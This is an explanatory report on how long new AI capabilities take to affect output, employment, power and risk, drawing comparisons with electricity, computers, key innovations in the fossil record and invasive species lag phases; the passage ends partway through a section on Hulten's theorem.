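# How long new AI capabilities take to change economies and risks

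## What counts as a lag and when the clock starts

New technologies usually exist for some time before they change how much an economy produces, who has work, or how safe people are. Economic historians have studied this delay for electric power and computers. Evolutionary biologists study a similar delay in the fossil record, where a new trait can appear millions of years before the plants or animals that carry it become common. Developers demonstrate new AI abilities every few months, and people disagree about how soon those abilities will affect output, employment, the balance of power between states, and the harm people can do to one another.

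In this report, a capability is something an AI system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Its impact lag is the time between the first demonstration and a stated, measurable effect on the economy, on power or on risk. The effect must be stated because people who disagree about how long a technology took have often started or stopped the clock at different events.

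### Invention and innovation, novelty and success

Most work on these delays relies on a distinction between invention and innovation. An invention is the first working version of a new thing, and an innovation is its successful introduction into the economy. Joseph Schumpeter argued in *The Theory of Economic Development* (1934) that inventions are "economically irrelevant" until somebody carries them into practice, which takes different aptitudes from inventing them. He thought new possibilities were "always present, abundantly accumulated by all sorts of people", but that people who act on them are rare.

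Sobel and Clemens (2022), in *Entrepreneurship, New Combinations of Resources, and the Profit-and-Loss System*, illustrate this with the upright electric vacuum cleaner. James Spangler, a department-store janitor, invented it in 1908; William Hoover bought the patent and built the company that sold it around the world. Sobel and Clemens add that most inventions never become innovations. A table of historical lags includes only technologies that eventually paid off, so its average delay doesn't measure the odds that a new technology will.

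Schumpeter also explained why the step from one to the other is hard. Someone doing a new thing has to guess at matters that an established manager knows from routine. People are reluctant to give up habits they follow without thinking. Resistance also comes from groups the change threatens, partners whose cooperation it needs, and customers who don't yet see why they should want it.

Douglas Erwin, a palaeobiologist at the Smithsonian Institution, brought Schumpeter's distinction into biology. Erwin (2017), in *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution*, uses "novelty" for the first appearance of a feature that ancestral species lacked. The feather is a novelty, and the many later kinds of feather are variations on it. Innovation comes when the novelty has changed the living world around it. Erwin tests for innovation by asking whether removing the organism from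 its ecological network would noticeably change how the network is structured or works. For at least 25 million years after grasses had split into their main groups, removing them would have made little difference. Palaeontologists call such a gap a macroevolutionary lag. We can apply the same test to a technology by asking whether output, prices or employment would look different without it.

Not all biologists use the words this way. Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, notes that some reserve "innovation" for new functions and "novelty" for new forms. Erwin's usage is more helpful for questions about delay because it gives separate names to the events that start and end the delay.

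Innovation can also happen with little novelty. Schumpeter wrote that an entrepreneur's innovations need not involve any invention. Erwin applied this to AI in a 2026 interview with *Nautilus*, *Where Does Novelty Come From?* Replacing programmers, or making money because people search the web differently, did not strike him as truly novel. Other aspects of AI seemed to him to do things that nobody could do before, though he said he did not understand the field well enough to be sure.

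### Key innovations, radiations and general-purpose technologies

Biologists have an older term, key innovation, for a new trait that lets organisms interact with their surroundings in a new way and so move into many niches they couldn't occupy before. Wainwright's *Key innovation and diversity in fish jaws* describes such traits as the main internal driver biologists propose for adaptive radiation, the rapid branching of one lineage into many forms suited to different ways of life. Darwin's finches in the Galápagos are the textbook example of adaptive radiation.

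Biologists call a trait a "key innovation" because of what happens after it appears. *Key innovations and the diversification of Hymenoptera* (2023), a study of ants, bees, wasps and their relatives, treats a trait as a candidate if it correlates strongly with a rise in the rate of diversification. The study acknowledges that this test would miss the connection if there were a time lag between the trait and the rise. Anyone who identifies important traits by their prompt effects will therefore conclude that important traits act quickly. Judging a technology by its first five years creates the same problem.

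A radiation can also start without a new trait. *A continuous fish fossil record reveals key insights into adaptive radiation* (2023) lists four possible triggers, the first three of which happen outside the organism: a lineage colonises a newly formed environment, new resources emerge, predators or competitors die out, or the lineage evolves a key innovation. *Adaptation, diversification and ecological opportunity in the extremophile radiation of Zoarcoidea*, a study of eelpouts and related fishes, adds that a radiation may need several new traits acting together.

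The nearest economic counterpart is the general-purpose technology, an idea Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out in 1995. (Economists shorten it to GPT, which is unrelated to the AI models of that name.) Such a technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving and so keeps lowering its users' costs, and makes it easier to invent and produce other things. Electric power and the computer are the standard examples, and Esposito and Zhang (2026) count AI as another in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*.

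Of the three properties, the spur to further invention adds the most delay to the definition. If much of a technology's value comes from the inventions it prompts, that value arrives only after those inventions are made. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that American productivity growth slowed at the start of both the electrical era and the information-technology era, which is at least consistent with such a delay.

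### The stages between a demonstration and an effect

An AI system that answers customers' questions for a software company is demonstrated when a developer shows it resolving a real query, perhaps once and under favourable conditions. It becomes a usable product when the company can connect it to its records and get acceptable answers at a known price. First adoption is when the company routes any queries to it, and intensive use comes when it handles most of them. The measurable effect is a change in a figure such as the company's cost per answer, the number of support staff in the country, or national output per hour.

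These stages can be years apart, and some never happen. A firm might use the tool for only one query in a hundred indefinitely. Economists therefore distinguish adoption, the share of people or firms that use a technology at all, from intensity of use, which is how much of their work they use it for.

One capability can also have several lags at the same time. Esposito and Zhang compare the support desk with an entrepreneur who uses the same AI to build a new software product. The established company already has customers, a queue of questions and a standard for a good answer. The entrepreneur may get code more cheaply at once, but still has to test demand, make the thing reliable and find buyers. Their model puts a shape on this difference. Suppose an improvement in AI leads founders to start ΔE extra projects a year, and each unfinished project has a rate ν of turning into a working product.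 For a short time *t* after the improvement:

- extra unfinished projects ≈ ΔE · *t*
- extra working products ≈ ½ · ν · ΔE · *t*²

If there are 1,000 extra projects a year and the completion rate is 0.2 a year (invented but reasonable numbers), the formulas give 250 projects and about six products after three months, and 1,000 projects and 100 products after a year. So new products appear slowly at first even when nothing has gone wrong. Hiring can come later still, because founders often do the early work themselves, without a salary. An economist could reasonably date the effect of this entrepreneur's AI from the business application, the prototype, the first sale or the first hire, and each choice gives a different lag.

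### Four technologies on one clock

Esposito and Zhang, who work at the AI company micro1, try to put earlier technologies and AI on a common timeline. For each one, they pick a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard (the version that became the common one), and they count years from the first usable product.

| Technology | Breakthrough | First usable product | Mass standard |
|---|---|---|---|
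| Electric power | Edison's lamp and the Pearl Street power station, 1879–82 | Niagara transmission line, 1896 | none given |
| Computing | Microprocessor, 1971 | Apple II, Commodore PET and TRS-80, 1977 | IBM PC, 1981 |
| Internet | none given | Commercial opening, 1995 | none given |
| AI | AlexNet, November 2012 | GPT-2, February 2019 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |

AlexNet was a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. GPT-2 was an early language model from OpenAI, and ChatGPT is OpenAI's chatbot. Based on these dates, going from breakthrough to product took fourteen years for electricity and six each for computing and AI. Going from product to mass standard took about four years.

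The figures are less solid than they look. The fourteen years are counted from the opening of Pearl Street in 1882, and counting from the lamp gives seventeen. The "about four" is based only on computing and AI, since the other two rows have no mass standard. GPT-2 is also a doubtful choice for a first usable product. It wrote passable paragraphs, but hardly anyone used it at work, whereas people could do their accounts on an Apple II. If ChatGPT is the first usable product, AI took ten years to get there from AlexNet, which is longer than computing took, and the two lags no longer look equal. If the breakthrough is instead the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and on which later language models are based, the lag to ChatGPT is five years.

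The same thing happens when the comparison turns to how fast people took the technology up. In 1984, seven years after the first mass-market personal computers, 25 percent of employed Americans used a computer at work. The share reached 46 percent in 1993. For generative AI, a survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming put it at 45 percent by the second quarter of 2026. Here is how long each took to get to roughly that level, from each of Esposito and Zhang's three starting points:

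| Clock starts at | Computers at work, to 46% | Generative AI at work, to 45% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough (1971; 2012) | 22 years | 13.5 years | 1.6 |
| First usable product (1977; 2019) | 16 years | about 7 years | 2.2 |
| Mass standard (1981; 2022) | 12 years | 3.5 years | 3.4 |

AI is ahead of the computer in every row, by between eight and a half and nine years. But the ratio between their lags doubles from top to bottom, because each later start shortens the computer's long lag and AI's short one by a similar number of years. "AI is spreading one and a half times as fast as the computer" and "AI is spreading three times as fast" are therefore both defensible summaries of the same survey data. The gap in years is steadier, but only because these particular dates put the stages almost equally far apart for computing and for AI. If the clock starts with the Apple II for computing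 and ChatGPT for AI, as the objection to GPT-2 suggests, AI's lead grows to more than twelve years and its speed to over four times the computer's.

Jovanovic and Rousseau choose different starting points again, dating the electrical era from 1894 and the information-technology era from 1971. In the table of dates, 1894 is two years before electricity's first usable product, while 1971 is the year of computing's breakthrough, six years before its first usable product. Comparing the two technologies from these years therefore includes four more years of early development for computing than for electricity. Electric motors supplied a tenth of American factory power about ten years after 1894, which was eight years after the Niagara line and 22 years after Pearl Street.

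Biologists also have to choose when to start the clock. *A global perspective on adaptive radiation* (Stroud, Day and colleagues, 2025) describes work showing that early four-limbed animals diversified widely only after some of them had evolved to eat plants, well after their move onto land. The lag is long if it is counted from the move onto land, but shorter if it is counted from the start of plant-eating.

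The end of a lag needs to be defined as carefully as its start. The survey of workers measures adoption, or whether they use AI for their jobs, while a share of factory horsepower is closer to a measure of intensity, so 45 percent of workers and a tenth of factory power measure different things. The wording of a survey question also affects the result. The US Census Bureau found 10 percent of businesses using AI in October 2025 and 17 percent a month later, after it had broadened its question from producing goods and services to any business function. Some lags have not ended yet. Esposito and Zhang find no sign in American payroll data up to early 2026 that industries more exposed to language models are gaining or losing jobs differently from others. That lag has only a minimum length so far, and the effect may never come.

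### One capability or all of AI, and an effect on what

A lag measured from a date like 2012 or 2022 describes AI as a whole and may not apply to any one capability. A general-purpose technology keeps improving, so at any moment some of its abilities have been in daily use for years and others were first demonstrated last month. The newer ones may reach users faster, because a company that already pays for an AI model, has connected it to its files and has trained its staff can adopt the next version with little extra effort. A long lag for AI since 2012 is therefore weak evidence that next year's new capability will take as long. It is also weak evidence that the capability will spread faster, since one that requires a different kind of product or a change in the law needs much more work before people can use it.

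The kind of effect matters as much. For a capability to move national output, a great many firms have to use it heavily. It can affect the balance of power when only one government fields it, and rival states may change their plans as soon as they expect that to happen. Danger can require even fewer people, perhaps only a small group with a working copy and bad intentions. The risk can therefore rise on the day the capability becomes available to such a group, even if the first harm comes years later or never. The same capability could take a long time to affect the economy and much less time to create danger. "The lag to risk" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the time until the risk rises or the time until the first harm, and people who use it in different senses will misunderstand each other.

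### What could cause the delay

Part of any delay may be arithmetic, because something that doubles every year from a tiny base stays too small to notice in a national total for a long time. Statisticians may also record new kinds of activity late. A capability may be worth little until people make further inventions that build on it. This resembles what Erwin calls potentiation, which Kempes (2026) describes in *How novelty arrives* as small evolutionary events that set the stage for a later novelty. Or the capability may already be good enough but lack suitable surroundings. *The White-Knight Hypothesis, or Does the Environment Limit Innovations?* (Wagner, 2017) separates mutation-limited traits, which the organism still lacks, from environment-limited traits, which it has but cannot yet benefit from in its surroundings. The matching terms for technology are capability-limited and environment-limited.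 Firms may have to rearrange their work before a new tool becomes profitable, as factories did for electric motors. They may also hold off because the full cost, including the time people spend checking and correcting the output, is still higher than the cost of the old way. Habit, law or opposition from people who stand to lose may slow a change that would already be profitable.

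## Delays in the fossil record between a new trait and its success

Palaeontologists can try to date both the start and the end of the delays they study, because those delays are over, whereas some of AI's lags have not ended and so can't be measured. The fossil dates have errors of millions of years, and palaeontologists don't all use the same kind of event to mark the end of a delay, but there are enough cases to compare.

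### Grasses and other flowering plants

Grasses are Erwin's standard example of a macroevolutionary lag. There are close to 12,000 species, and grassy landscapes cover over a quarter of the planet's land, according to *A 23‐million‐year record of morphological evolution within Neotropical grass pollen*. The introduction to Erwin's interview in Nautilus says grasses first appeared 55 million years ago and calls them "ecological nobodies" for a long time after that. More recently, *The stepwise rise of angiosperm‐dominated terrestrial ecosystems* (Ding, Silvestro and colleagues, 2025) dated the oldest grass fossils to between 113 and 101 million years ago, which makes grasses about twice as old.

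Grasslands came much later. Ding and colleagues report that the grasses of open country were already varied by about 33 million years ago, but still grew mostly under trees and in forest glades. The educational site Earth@Home places the great increase in grass fossils in the Neogene, which began 23 million years ago, and attributes it to a climate that favoured open land. *Reconstructing Cenozoic grasslands in North America and western Eurasia* uses phytoliths, the microscopic grains of silica that grasses leave behind, to date grasslands rich in cool-season grasses to roughly the same time, in climates warmer and wetter than today's.

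The lag up to 23 million years ago is 32 million years using the older estimate of the starting date and 78 to 90 million using the newer one. Rare plants leave few fossils, so the first known fossil of a group that was rare at first probably dates from after the group originated, and new finds tend to lengthen the estimated lag.

Grasses are distinctive in having two routes for making starch and two for making lignin, the substance that stiffens plant tissue. In *Genomes of Poaceae relatives reveal key metabolic innovations*, Takeda-Kimura, Moore and colleagues (2026) traced key steps in that chemistry to before the origin of the grass family. A lack of those steps therefore doesn't explain why grasses took roughly another 80 million years to succeed.

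Flowering plants as a whole had a similar history on a larger scale. Their oldest certain fossils are about 135 million years old, and their lineages multiplied quickly between 125 and 100 million years ago. At Torres Vedras in Portugal, in deposits roughly 120 million years old, they account for about 62 percent of the species but only 18 percent of the specimens. In a fossil flora from Wyoming, some 50 million years younger, they made up 61 percent of the species but covered only 12 percent of the ground. In the North American pollen record, they led in number of species about ten million years before they led in abundance. Part of this gap may be a measurement error, because many early flowering plants relied on insects for pollination and so put little pollen into the air. But the counts at Torres Vedras and Wyoming don't depend on pollen, and they also show that flowering plants had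 many species well before they became dominant.

### Fishes, squid, clams and mammals

The best-dated delay belongs to the zoarcoids, a group of fishes that includes eelpouts and wolffishes. Proteins in their blood stop ice from forming in it, which lets them live in water cold enough to freeze other fishes. Christine Thacker, in *Adaptation, diversification and ecological opportunity in the extremophile radiation of Zoarcoidea*, sets out the order of events:

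- About 33 million years ago, ice sheets began to form in Antarctica.
- By 25 million years ago at the latest, the common ancestor of all living zoarcoids had the antifreeze proteins.
- About 18 million years ago, the group began to branch into new species faster, in cool northern seas.
- About 14 million years ago, another long period of global cooling began.
- Between 8 and 5 million years ago, zoarcoids moved into polar waters and the deep sea. One family, the eelpouts proper, sped up a second time about 6.2 million years ago.

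So the first burst came at least 7 million years after the proteins evolved, and the second came 11 million years later. The first burst didn't happen in the polar seas, where antifreeze would seem most useful.

Other fishes show similar gaps. Flatfishes have both eyes on one side of the head, so they can lie on the seabed and look up with both. At least 12 million years passed between the origin of this trait and any faster branching into new species. An earlier analysis of spiny-finned fishes found 27 such accelerations, and Thacker notes that most came some time after their supposed key trait. Rockfishes of the eastern Pacific, the fastest-branching lineage of all, are an exception. Their likely key traits, bearing live young and keeping to narrow bands of depth, coincide with the increase in species.

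Squid and cuttlefish had split by about 101 million years ago, when the living groups were taking shape in the open ocean. *Rapid mid-Cretaceous diversification of squid and cuttlefish preceded radiation into coastal niches* reports that some lineages spread into today's coastal habitats only after the mass extinction 66 million years ago, when shallow waters had recovered. Mammals had lived alongside the dinosaurs for well over 100 million years before that extinction, and *Geologically calibrated mammalian tree and its correlation with global events* places the diversification of their orders, groups such as rodents and whales, after it.

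In *Approaches to Macroevolution*, Jablonski finds long delays in the fossil record between the appearance and the success of three features that should have succeeded immediately: complex networks of genes that regulate one another, warm-bloodedness in mammals, and a partnership with bacteria that live inside the body and make food from chemicals. Lucinid clams today, for example, carry such bacteria in their gills and can feed in mud that contains little other food. Jablonski doesn't give a figure for the length of the delays.

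Here are the cases that have usable dates, in millions of years:

| Group | Clock starts | Clock stops | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasses | Oldest fossils, 113–101 ago | Fossils become abundant, 23 ago | 78–90 |
| Flowering plants in North America | Most species | Most abundant | about 10 |
| Zoarcoid fishes | Antifreeze proteins, by 25 ago | Faster branching, 18 ago | at least 7 |
| Eelpout family | First burst in the wider group, 18 ago | Second burst, 6.2 ago | about 11 |
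| Flatfishes | Eye migration | Faster branching | at least 12 |
| Squid and cuttlefish | Split between lineages, 101 ago | Spread along coasts, after 66 ago | at least 35 |

The longest delay is thirteen times the shortest, partly because the delays are measured to different kinds of events. The fish delays end when species multiply, while the delay for grasses ends when they become common, which usually happens later. Jablonski calls diversification and ecological dominance "two very different issues".

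### The Cambrian animals

In the Cambrian explosion, which began about 540 million years ago, most of the major animal body plans appear in the fossil record within a fairly short time. Even this apparently sudden change involved delays, since some of what made it possible was much older and much of its effect on life in the sea came later.

Erwin's example of the older part is the distal enhancer, a kind of genetic switch that can turn on a gene from tens of thousands of DNA letters away. It lets an animal use one gene in many parts of the body. Erwin says in Nautilus that all animals have had these switches for 600 million years, but that sponges, jellyfish and corals don't use them, while flies, molluscs and vertebrates use them all the time. Animals may also have had to wait for more oxygen in the atmosphere.

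Knope, Heim and colleagues (2015), in *Limited role of functional differentiation in early diversification of animals*, measured the later part. They classified 18,621 genera of marine animals by where they lived relative to the sea floor, how they moved and how they fed, and counted each combination as one way of life. To work out how many ways of life to expect in each interval, they drew as many genera at random from the whole record as had lived in that interval, and repeated the draw 10,000 times.

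Cambrian animals had far fewer ways of life than expected. Their bodies differed greatly, but animals with very different bodies can live in similar ways, as tuna and squid do as fast-swimming predators of open water. New ways of life appeared fastest about 488 million years ago, in the Early Ordovician. The two largest breaks in the fossil record were the mass extinctions of 252 and 66 million years ago. Within about 20 million years, 14 new or returning ways of life appeared after the first and 10 after the second. The total stayed within the expected range only after the second extinction.

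Knope and colleagues also compared classes, which are large groupings such as bivalves and gastropods. The classes with the most ways of life 445 million years ago did not have more genera than other classes at that time, but they did 444 million years later. The early number of ways of life accounts for 56 percent of the later variation in the number of genera. The comparison includes only classes that survived. Among those, early variety in ways of life was associated with success after later catastrophes.

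### Marine families that peaked late

Kröger and Penny (2020), in *Skeletal marine animal biodiversity is built by families with long macroevolutionary lag times*, examined whether long delays are normal across the marine fossil record, which we can't judge from a list of striking cases. They tracked the diversity of families of animals with skeletons, excluding colonial ones such as corals, from each family's first appearance to its peak. "Early burst" families reached peak diversity soon after they appeared, while long-lag families took much longer.

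Long-lag families became increasingly predominant over the roughly 540 million years since the Cambrian began. They lasted longer than early-burst families, their diversity fluctuated less, and their genera occupied more places and tolerated a wider range of conditions. Kröger and Penny found that long-lag families did not favour habits known to protect against extinction. They instead interpret the trend as the result of a change in marine ecosystems, which became better able to support many kinds of animal together.

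A family that dies out after 20 million years cannot take 50 million years to reach its peak, so long lags and long survival will go together to some extent whatever the cause. The finding that long-lag families lasted longer is therefore weaker evidence than the findings about niche breadth and geographic spread, which don't follow from the definition of lag in the same way.

Another 2020 analysis covered nearly 20,000 fossil genera and about 30,000 living ones, according to Stanford Earth's *How did marine animals become so diverse?*. UConn Today's *Paleontologists Discover Why the Oceans are So Diverse* reports that the most diverse animals in today's oceans, such as fish, molluscs and crustaceans, built up their numbers slowly and steadily and were well protected from extinction. Both results suggest that a slow start is common among groups that became important, but neither shows how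 likely a slow-starting group is to become important.

### Three kinds of explanation

Jablonski sorts the proposed causes of macroevolutionary lags into artefacts, intrinsic changes and external events.

An apparent delay can be an artefact of the evidence or of arithmetic. Even steady exponential growth produces a long period with few species. The fossil record has gaps, so a group may have been thriving in places that left no fossils. When biologists reconstruct a family tree from living species alone, they can't see the extinct relatives, which may have had the trait earlier or branched just as fast without it. Biologists also often estimate a group's age from the genetic differences between its living members, a method called the molecular clock. Budd and Mann (2020) argue in *Survival and selection biases in early animal evolution* that this method systematically overestimates ages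 for early animals, because the groups that survived are an unusual sample. An inflated age makes the delay look longer than it was, while a missing early fossil makes it look shorter.

Intrinsic changes happen in the organism itself. Many key innovations are the last step in a chain of changes, and the most conspicuous step may come earlier. Icefishes and their relatives in the Southern Ocean, for instance, had antifreeze before they spread there, but they also lost some bone and built up fat. These changes made them lighter, which let them move from the sea floor into open water even though they have no swim bladder. Some changes in a chain may be unrelated to the conspicuous trait. A change that gives species wider geographic ranges, for example, can alter how often they split or die out, and so start a diversification long after the other changes are in place.

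Biologists can test the idea of a chain. If the striking trait was necessary but not sufficient for success, a very diverse group should have close relatives that share the trait but never grew to many species. Jablonski lists eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), most major branches of plants, mammals, and the group of sea urchins that includes sand dollars as likely examples. Sea urchins as a whole evolved slowest at the beginning and sped up in later bursts that coincided with new ways of feeding.

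External events that can trigger a trait's success include the loss of competitors and changes in climate that expand a lineage's habitat. Wagner's environment-limited traits succeed only after changes of this kind. In Colombia, the extinction 66 million years ago broke up open forests where conifers were the tallest trees, and over about 6 million years flowering plants formed a closed rainforest much like the modern one.

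Jablonski's main conclusion is that prolific diversification often needs both intrinsic and external changes, and he adds "almost always?" in brackets. These changes can combine even when they occur far apart in time. Zoarcoids, for example, had antifreeze and cold seas for millions of years before their first burst of diversification. Thacker concludes that adaptations, changes in the genome, climate and access to new habitats were each necessary but not enough alone.

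That conclusion is plausible but hard to refute, because with several possible ingredients and millions of years to search, someone can nearly always find one that arrived shortly before the burst. It is more convincing when several lineages had the same ingredient and only those that experienced the external change flourished.

### Successes and failures picked out in hindsight

Some groups evolved impressive traits but still have few species. Flamingos feed with their heads upside down, straining food through a highly modified bill, and anteaters have lost their teeth and catch insects with a very long tongue. Both differ greatly in form from their ancestors. Other groups diversified without any recognisable new trait. Some traits accompanied diversification in some lineages but not in others. Jablonski's examples are the second set of jaws in the throats of many fishes, and multicellularity.

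How long a new trait takes to succeed depends on what counts as success. Barua and Mikheyev (2020), in *Toxin expression in snake venom evolves rapidly with constant shifts*, note that biologists have defined key innovations in many ways, and they favour entry into new ways of life over the number of species that result. By that standard a flamingo's bill is a success, because it gives a few species a way of feeding that hardly any other bird has. They studied 52 venomous snakes and found that the mix of toxins had evolved in repeated jumps over about 60 million years, as one would expect if venom kept giving snakes access to new prey. But they know of no clear way for a change in venom to split one population into two species, so they regard its effect on the number of snake species as unsettled.

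The larger difficulty is that biologists work in hindsight, noticing an important group and then looking back along its lineage to find a trait to credit. They rarely count how many of the new traits that appeared in some period led to anything. Thacker makes this point about fishes, in which genetic variation that led nowhere, or hasn't yet, may go unnoticed. She suggests that many lineages may be ready to radiate and lack only an opportunity, which is close to Schumpeter's view of inventions.

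Darters, guppies and grunters have unusual forms of parental care that look like good candidates for a key innovation. Thacker thinks most of their diversification came instead from moving into rivers and streams, which divide populations from each other. If she is right, parental care may explain less of their success than it seems to. To separate the two causes, biologists would have to rerun evolution from the same starting point, which is possible only with fast-breeding organisms, such as the laboratory bacteria that evolved the ability to feed on citrate.

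### How far the comparison with technology holds

Erwin's 2026 book *The Origins of the New* applies the same distinction between novelty and innovation, and the idea of potentiation, to the history of life, culture and technology. Kempes reports that Erwin considers potentiation essential to explaining the history of life.

In the Nautilus interview, Erwin says he thinks the concepts in his framework are useful across fields "without there being some universal formula". He rejects the view that there is no general theory, only a separate story for each case. He also rejects the view, which he attributes to some of his colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute, that a mathematical formula underlies novelty and innovation everywhere. He says nobody can identify a potentiating change before the novelty it enables has appeared. If so, his framework can help explain a past delay, but we can't use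 it to predict which present invention is about to matter.

The same kinds of cause do apply to technology. A technology's delay can be an artefact of measurement, or it can result from missing inventions or unsuitable surroundings, and often more than one of these is likely. Comparing relatives also works for technology. If two countries have the same machine and it transforms industry in only one of them, the difference probably lies in their surroundings, as it does for lineages that share a trait but differ in their success.

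The lengths of the fossil delays don't carry over to inventions. Erwin mentions patents that earned nothing for 10, 50 or 100 years. The gaps in the table of fossil cases run from 7 to 90 million years, which is between 70,000 and 9 million times as long, and no single factor would convert one set into the other. Evolution takes place over generations and is affected by events such as continental drift and the growth of ice sheets, while an invention's delay depends largely on what people decide to do.

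People can also plan. A lineage can't evolve a trait in preparation for conditions 10 million years away, and it must survive at every step on the way. Grasses had to survive in forest glades before there was open country for them to spread into. A company can lose money for years because its investors expect a market to appear, and it can build what the market lacks, such as charging stations for electric cars that few people own yet. When a missing complement, something else a technology needs to succeed, is expensive but obvious, people should supply it much sooner than evolution would.

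Technologies are also much easier to copy than biological traits. Fishes evolved the helical type of antifreeze protein four separate times, because a lineage without it usually had no way to get it from another. A firm can license a design, hire the people who made it or take the product apart. Bacteria do pass genes to one another, related species interbreed, and lucinid clams get an entire metabolism by housing another organism. But such transfers are exceptions among animals and plants, while technologies normally spread this way.

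*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) ignores this, and its argument suffers. It divides the history of AI since 1943 into eras, some with geological names such as Paleozoic and Mesozoic, and treats national AI systems as populations that isolation drives apart into separate species. It presents this divergence as a mathematical necessity. The argument needs only the premise that different governments and institutions want different things from a model, such as lower cost or stricter control of data, so it would work equally well without biology. The biological part is the weakest, because AI developers in different countries read each other's papers and adopt each other's methods, and isolated species can't do anything similar.

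Planning and copying would both shorten technological lags, but people can also lengthen them. Governments ban products, professions defend their licences, and a company may buy a patent to keep the invention out of use. A lineage's competitors and predators cannot foresee a useful trait and act to stop its spread. Fossil lags therefore give neither an upper nor a lower limit on how long a technology will take to succeed.

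## Delays produced by arithmetic and measurement

Part of the delay between a new technology and its effects would occur even without obstacles, because of how growth adds up and what official statistics count. Jablonski describes delays of this kind among the artefacts in the fossil record. To judge whether regulation, habit or a missing invention caused a slow start, we need to know how slow it would have been without these obstacles.

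### Growth from a small base

Economists often describe the spread of a new product with a logistic curve. People tend to adopt a product after seeing others use it, so the number of new users depends on how many people already have it and how many don't. If *s* is the share of people using the product, that share grows at a rate of *r* · *s* · (1 − *s*) a year, where *r* is a constant. While *s* is small, (1 − *s*) is close to 1 and use grows exponentially. Growth slows later because few people are left to adopt the product.

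The easiest way to calculate with this logistic curve is to use the ratio of users to non-users, which grows by the same factor every year. If use doubles yearly at first, the ratio keeps doubling yearly. The ratio is 1 to 999 at 0.1 percent use and 1 to 9 at 10 percent, so getting from one to the other requires a 111-fold rise, which takes 6.8 doublings, or 6.8 years. Getting from 10 to 50 percent requires only a ninefold rise, which takes 3.2 years.

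| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share using the technology | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6% | 20% | 51% | 80% |

This technology followed the same rule throughout, and nothing happened in year 7 to set it off. Someone who first heard of it that year would still think it had done nothing for years and then suddenly taken off.

If a technology's users double every year, each tenfold reduction in its starting share of the population adds 3.3 years to the time it needs to reach a given share. A prototype with ten users in a country of 100 million people would need more than 13 years to reach 0.1 percent of the population.

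The arithmetic starts from a given doubling time. If the ratio doubled every two years, every interval would be twice as long, and we would still have to explain why it didn't double faster. Price, trust and the need for training all affect how fast it doubles. So a logistic curve can explain why most of the change comes late in the period, but not why the period lasts ten years rather than five.

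### Species that stay rare for decades

Ecologists have a similar problem with introduced species, some of which stay rare for a long time and then spread rapidly. The Brazilian peppertree, a popular garden plant, took almost 60 years to overrun Florida's natural areas, according to UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural institute. *Lag times and exotic species* (Crooks, 2005) distinguishes the "inherent lag" that comes with any exponential growth from much longer delays, which can end when the invader or its environment changes.

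To tell them apart, ecologists compare actual growth with the fastest growth possible. *Population growth lags in introduced species* (Kelly, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2021) does this for 36 introduced populations of hoofed mammals. It calculates how fast each herd could have grown from its founding number, given how many young the species bears, how early it matures and how long it lives. On St Matthew Island in Alaska, 29 reindeer became 6,000 in 19 years. That herd doubled every 2.5 years and could at best have doubled every 2.4, so it had no lag to explain. Sika deer in Poland went from 54 to 121 in 29 years, doubling every 25 years when they could have doubled every 2.4.

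Of the 36 populations, 17 grew significantly more slowly than the model predicted. Kelly and colleagues examined rainfall, competitors, predators, hunting and length of pregnancy as possible causes, but none of them explained which herds lagged or by how much.

A cautious reader might not take the 17 at face value, because most of these populations have only two counts, one at the start and one later.

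A herd that fills its range in 20 years and then stops growing looks slow if it isn't counted again until year 100. All 12 populations counted more than 40 years after release were classed as lagging, compared with 5 of the 24 counted within about 30 years. Slow-growing herds may also take longer to reach their largest recorded size, and two counts aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

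For plants, the evidence comes from dated herbarium specimens, and the method of analysis affects the result even more. Aikio, Duncan and Hulme (2010), in *Lag-phases in alien plant invasions*, looked for a bend in the running total of specimens of each species and found a lag in at least 95 percent of their New Zealand cases. Hyndman, Mesgaran and Cousens (2015), in *Statistical issues with using herbarium data for the estimation of invasion lag-phases*, reanalysed the same data and found a lag in 28 percent. Their reanalysis of a similar study of the American Midwest lowered the figure from 77 to 40 percent.

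Hyndman and colleagues used yearly counts, because errors in a running total carry over from one year to the next. To allow for how hard botanists were looking, they modeled the number of specimens of a species in year *t* as *N* · exp(*f*(*t*)), where *N* is the number of specimens of all alien plants collected that year. A species has a lag if *f* stays flat up to some year and then rises.

Even this method can find lags that didn't happen. It found a 52-year lag in Australia for *Cakile maritima*, a seashore plant, although specimens from those years show that the plant was already spreading along the south coast. It also found a 92-year lag for a pasture grass in New Zealand, but that lag disappeared when Hyndman and colleagues treated years without specimens as missing data. Nobody had collected the grass for more than six decades, so it is unknown how common it was during that time.

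Robeck, Essl and colleagues (2024), in *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase*, applied the improved method to 5,711 records, each of one species in one region. They found lags in about a third, averaging roughly 40 years. The longest was 320 years, for the sycamore in Britain. Among species that had invaded more than one region, 58 percent lagged in some regions but not in others. Growth from a small base would not produce that difference, so many of these delays probably depended partly on the region.

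We can apply the ecologists' test to technology by checking whether the ratio of users to non-users grows at a steady rate. Surveys found that 25 percent of American workers used a computer at work in 1984 and 46 percent in 1993, so the ratio doubled about every six and a half years. If the ratio had always grown at that rate, computer use would have passed 0.1 percent in 1928, before electronic computers existed. Computer use must therefore have spread much faster early on than it did later. A small starting base can't explain why computers took so long to reach half of all workers, and something else must have slowed their spread after 1984.

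Changes in data collection also distort figures for technology. Botanists collect more specimens of a weed once it has become a nuisance, which exaggerates its spread. Statistical agencies likewise add or reword questions about a technology once it attracts attention, as the Census Bureau did for AI.

### Small shares of a large economy

A widely used technology may still have little effect on national output if it improves only a small part of that output. Economists estimate the effect with a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under this theorem, a small improvement raises the whole economy's total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by the percentage cost saving multiplied by the improved activity's share of output.

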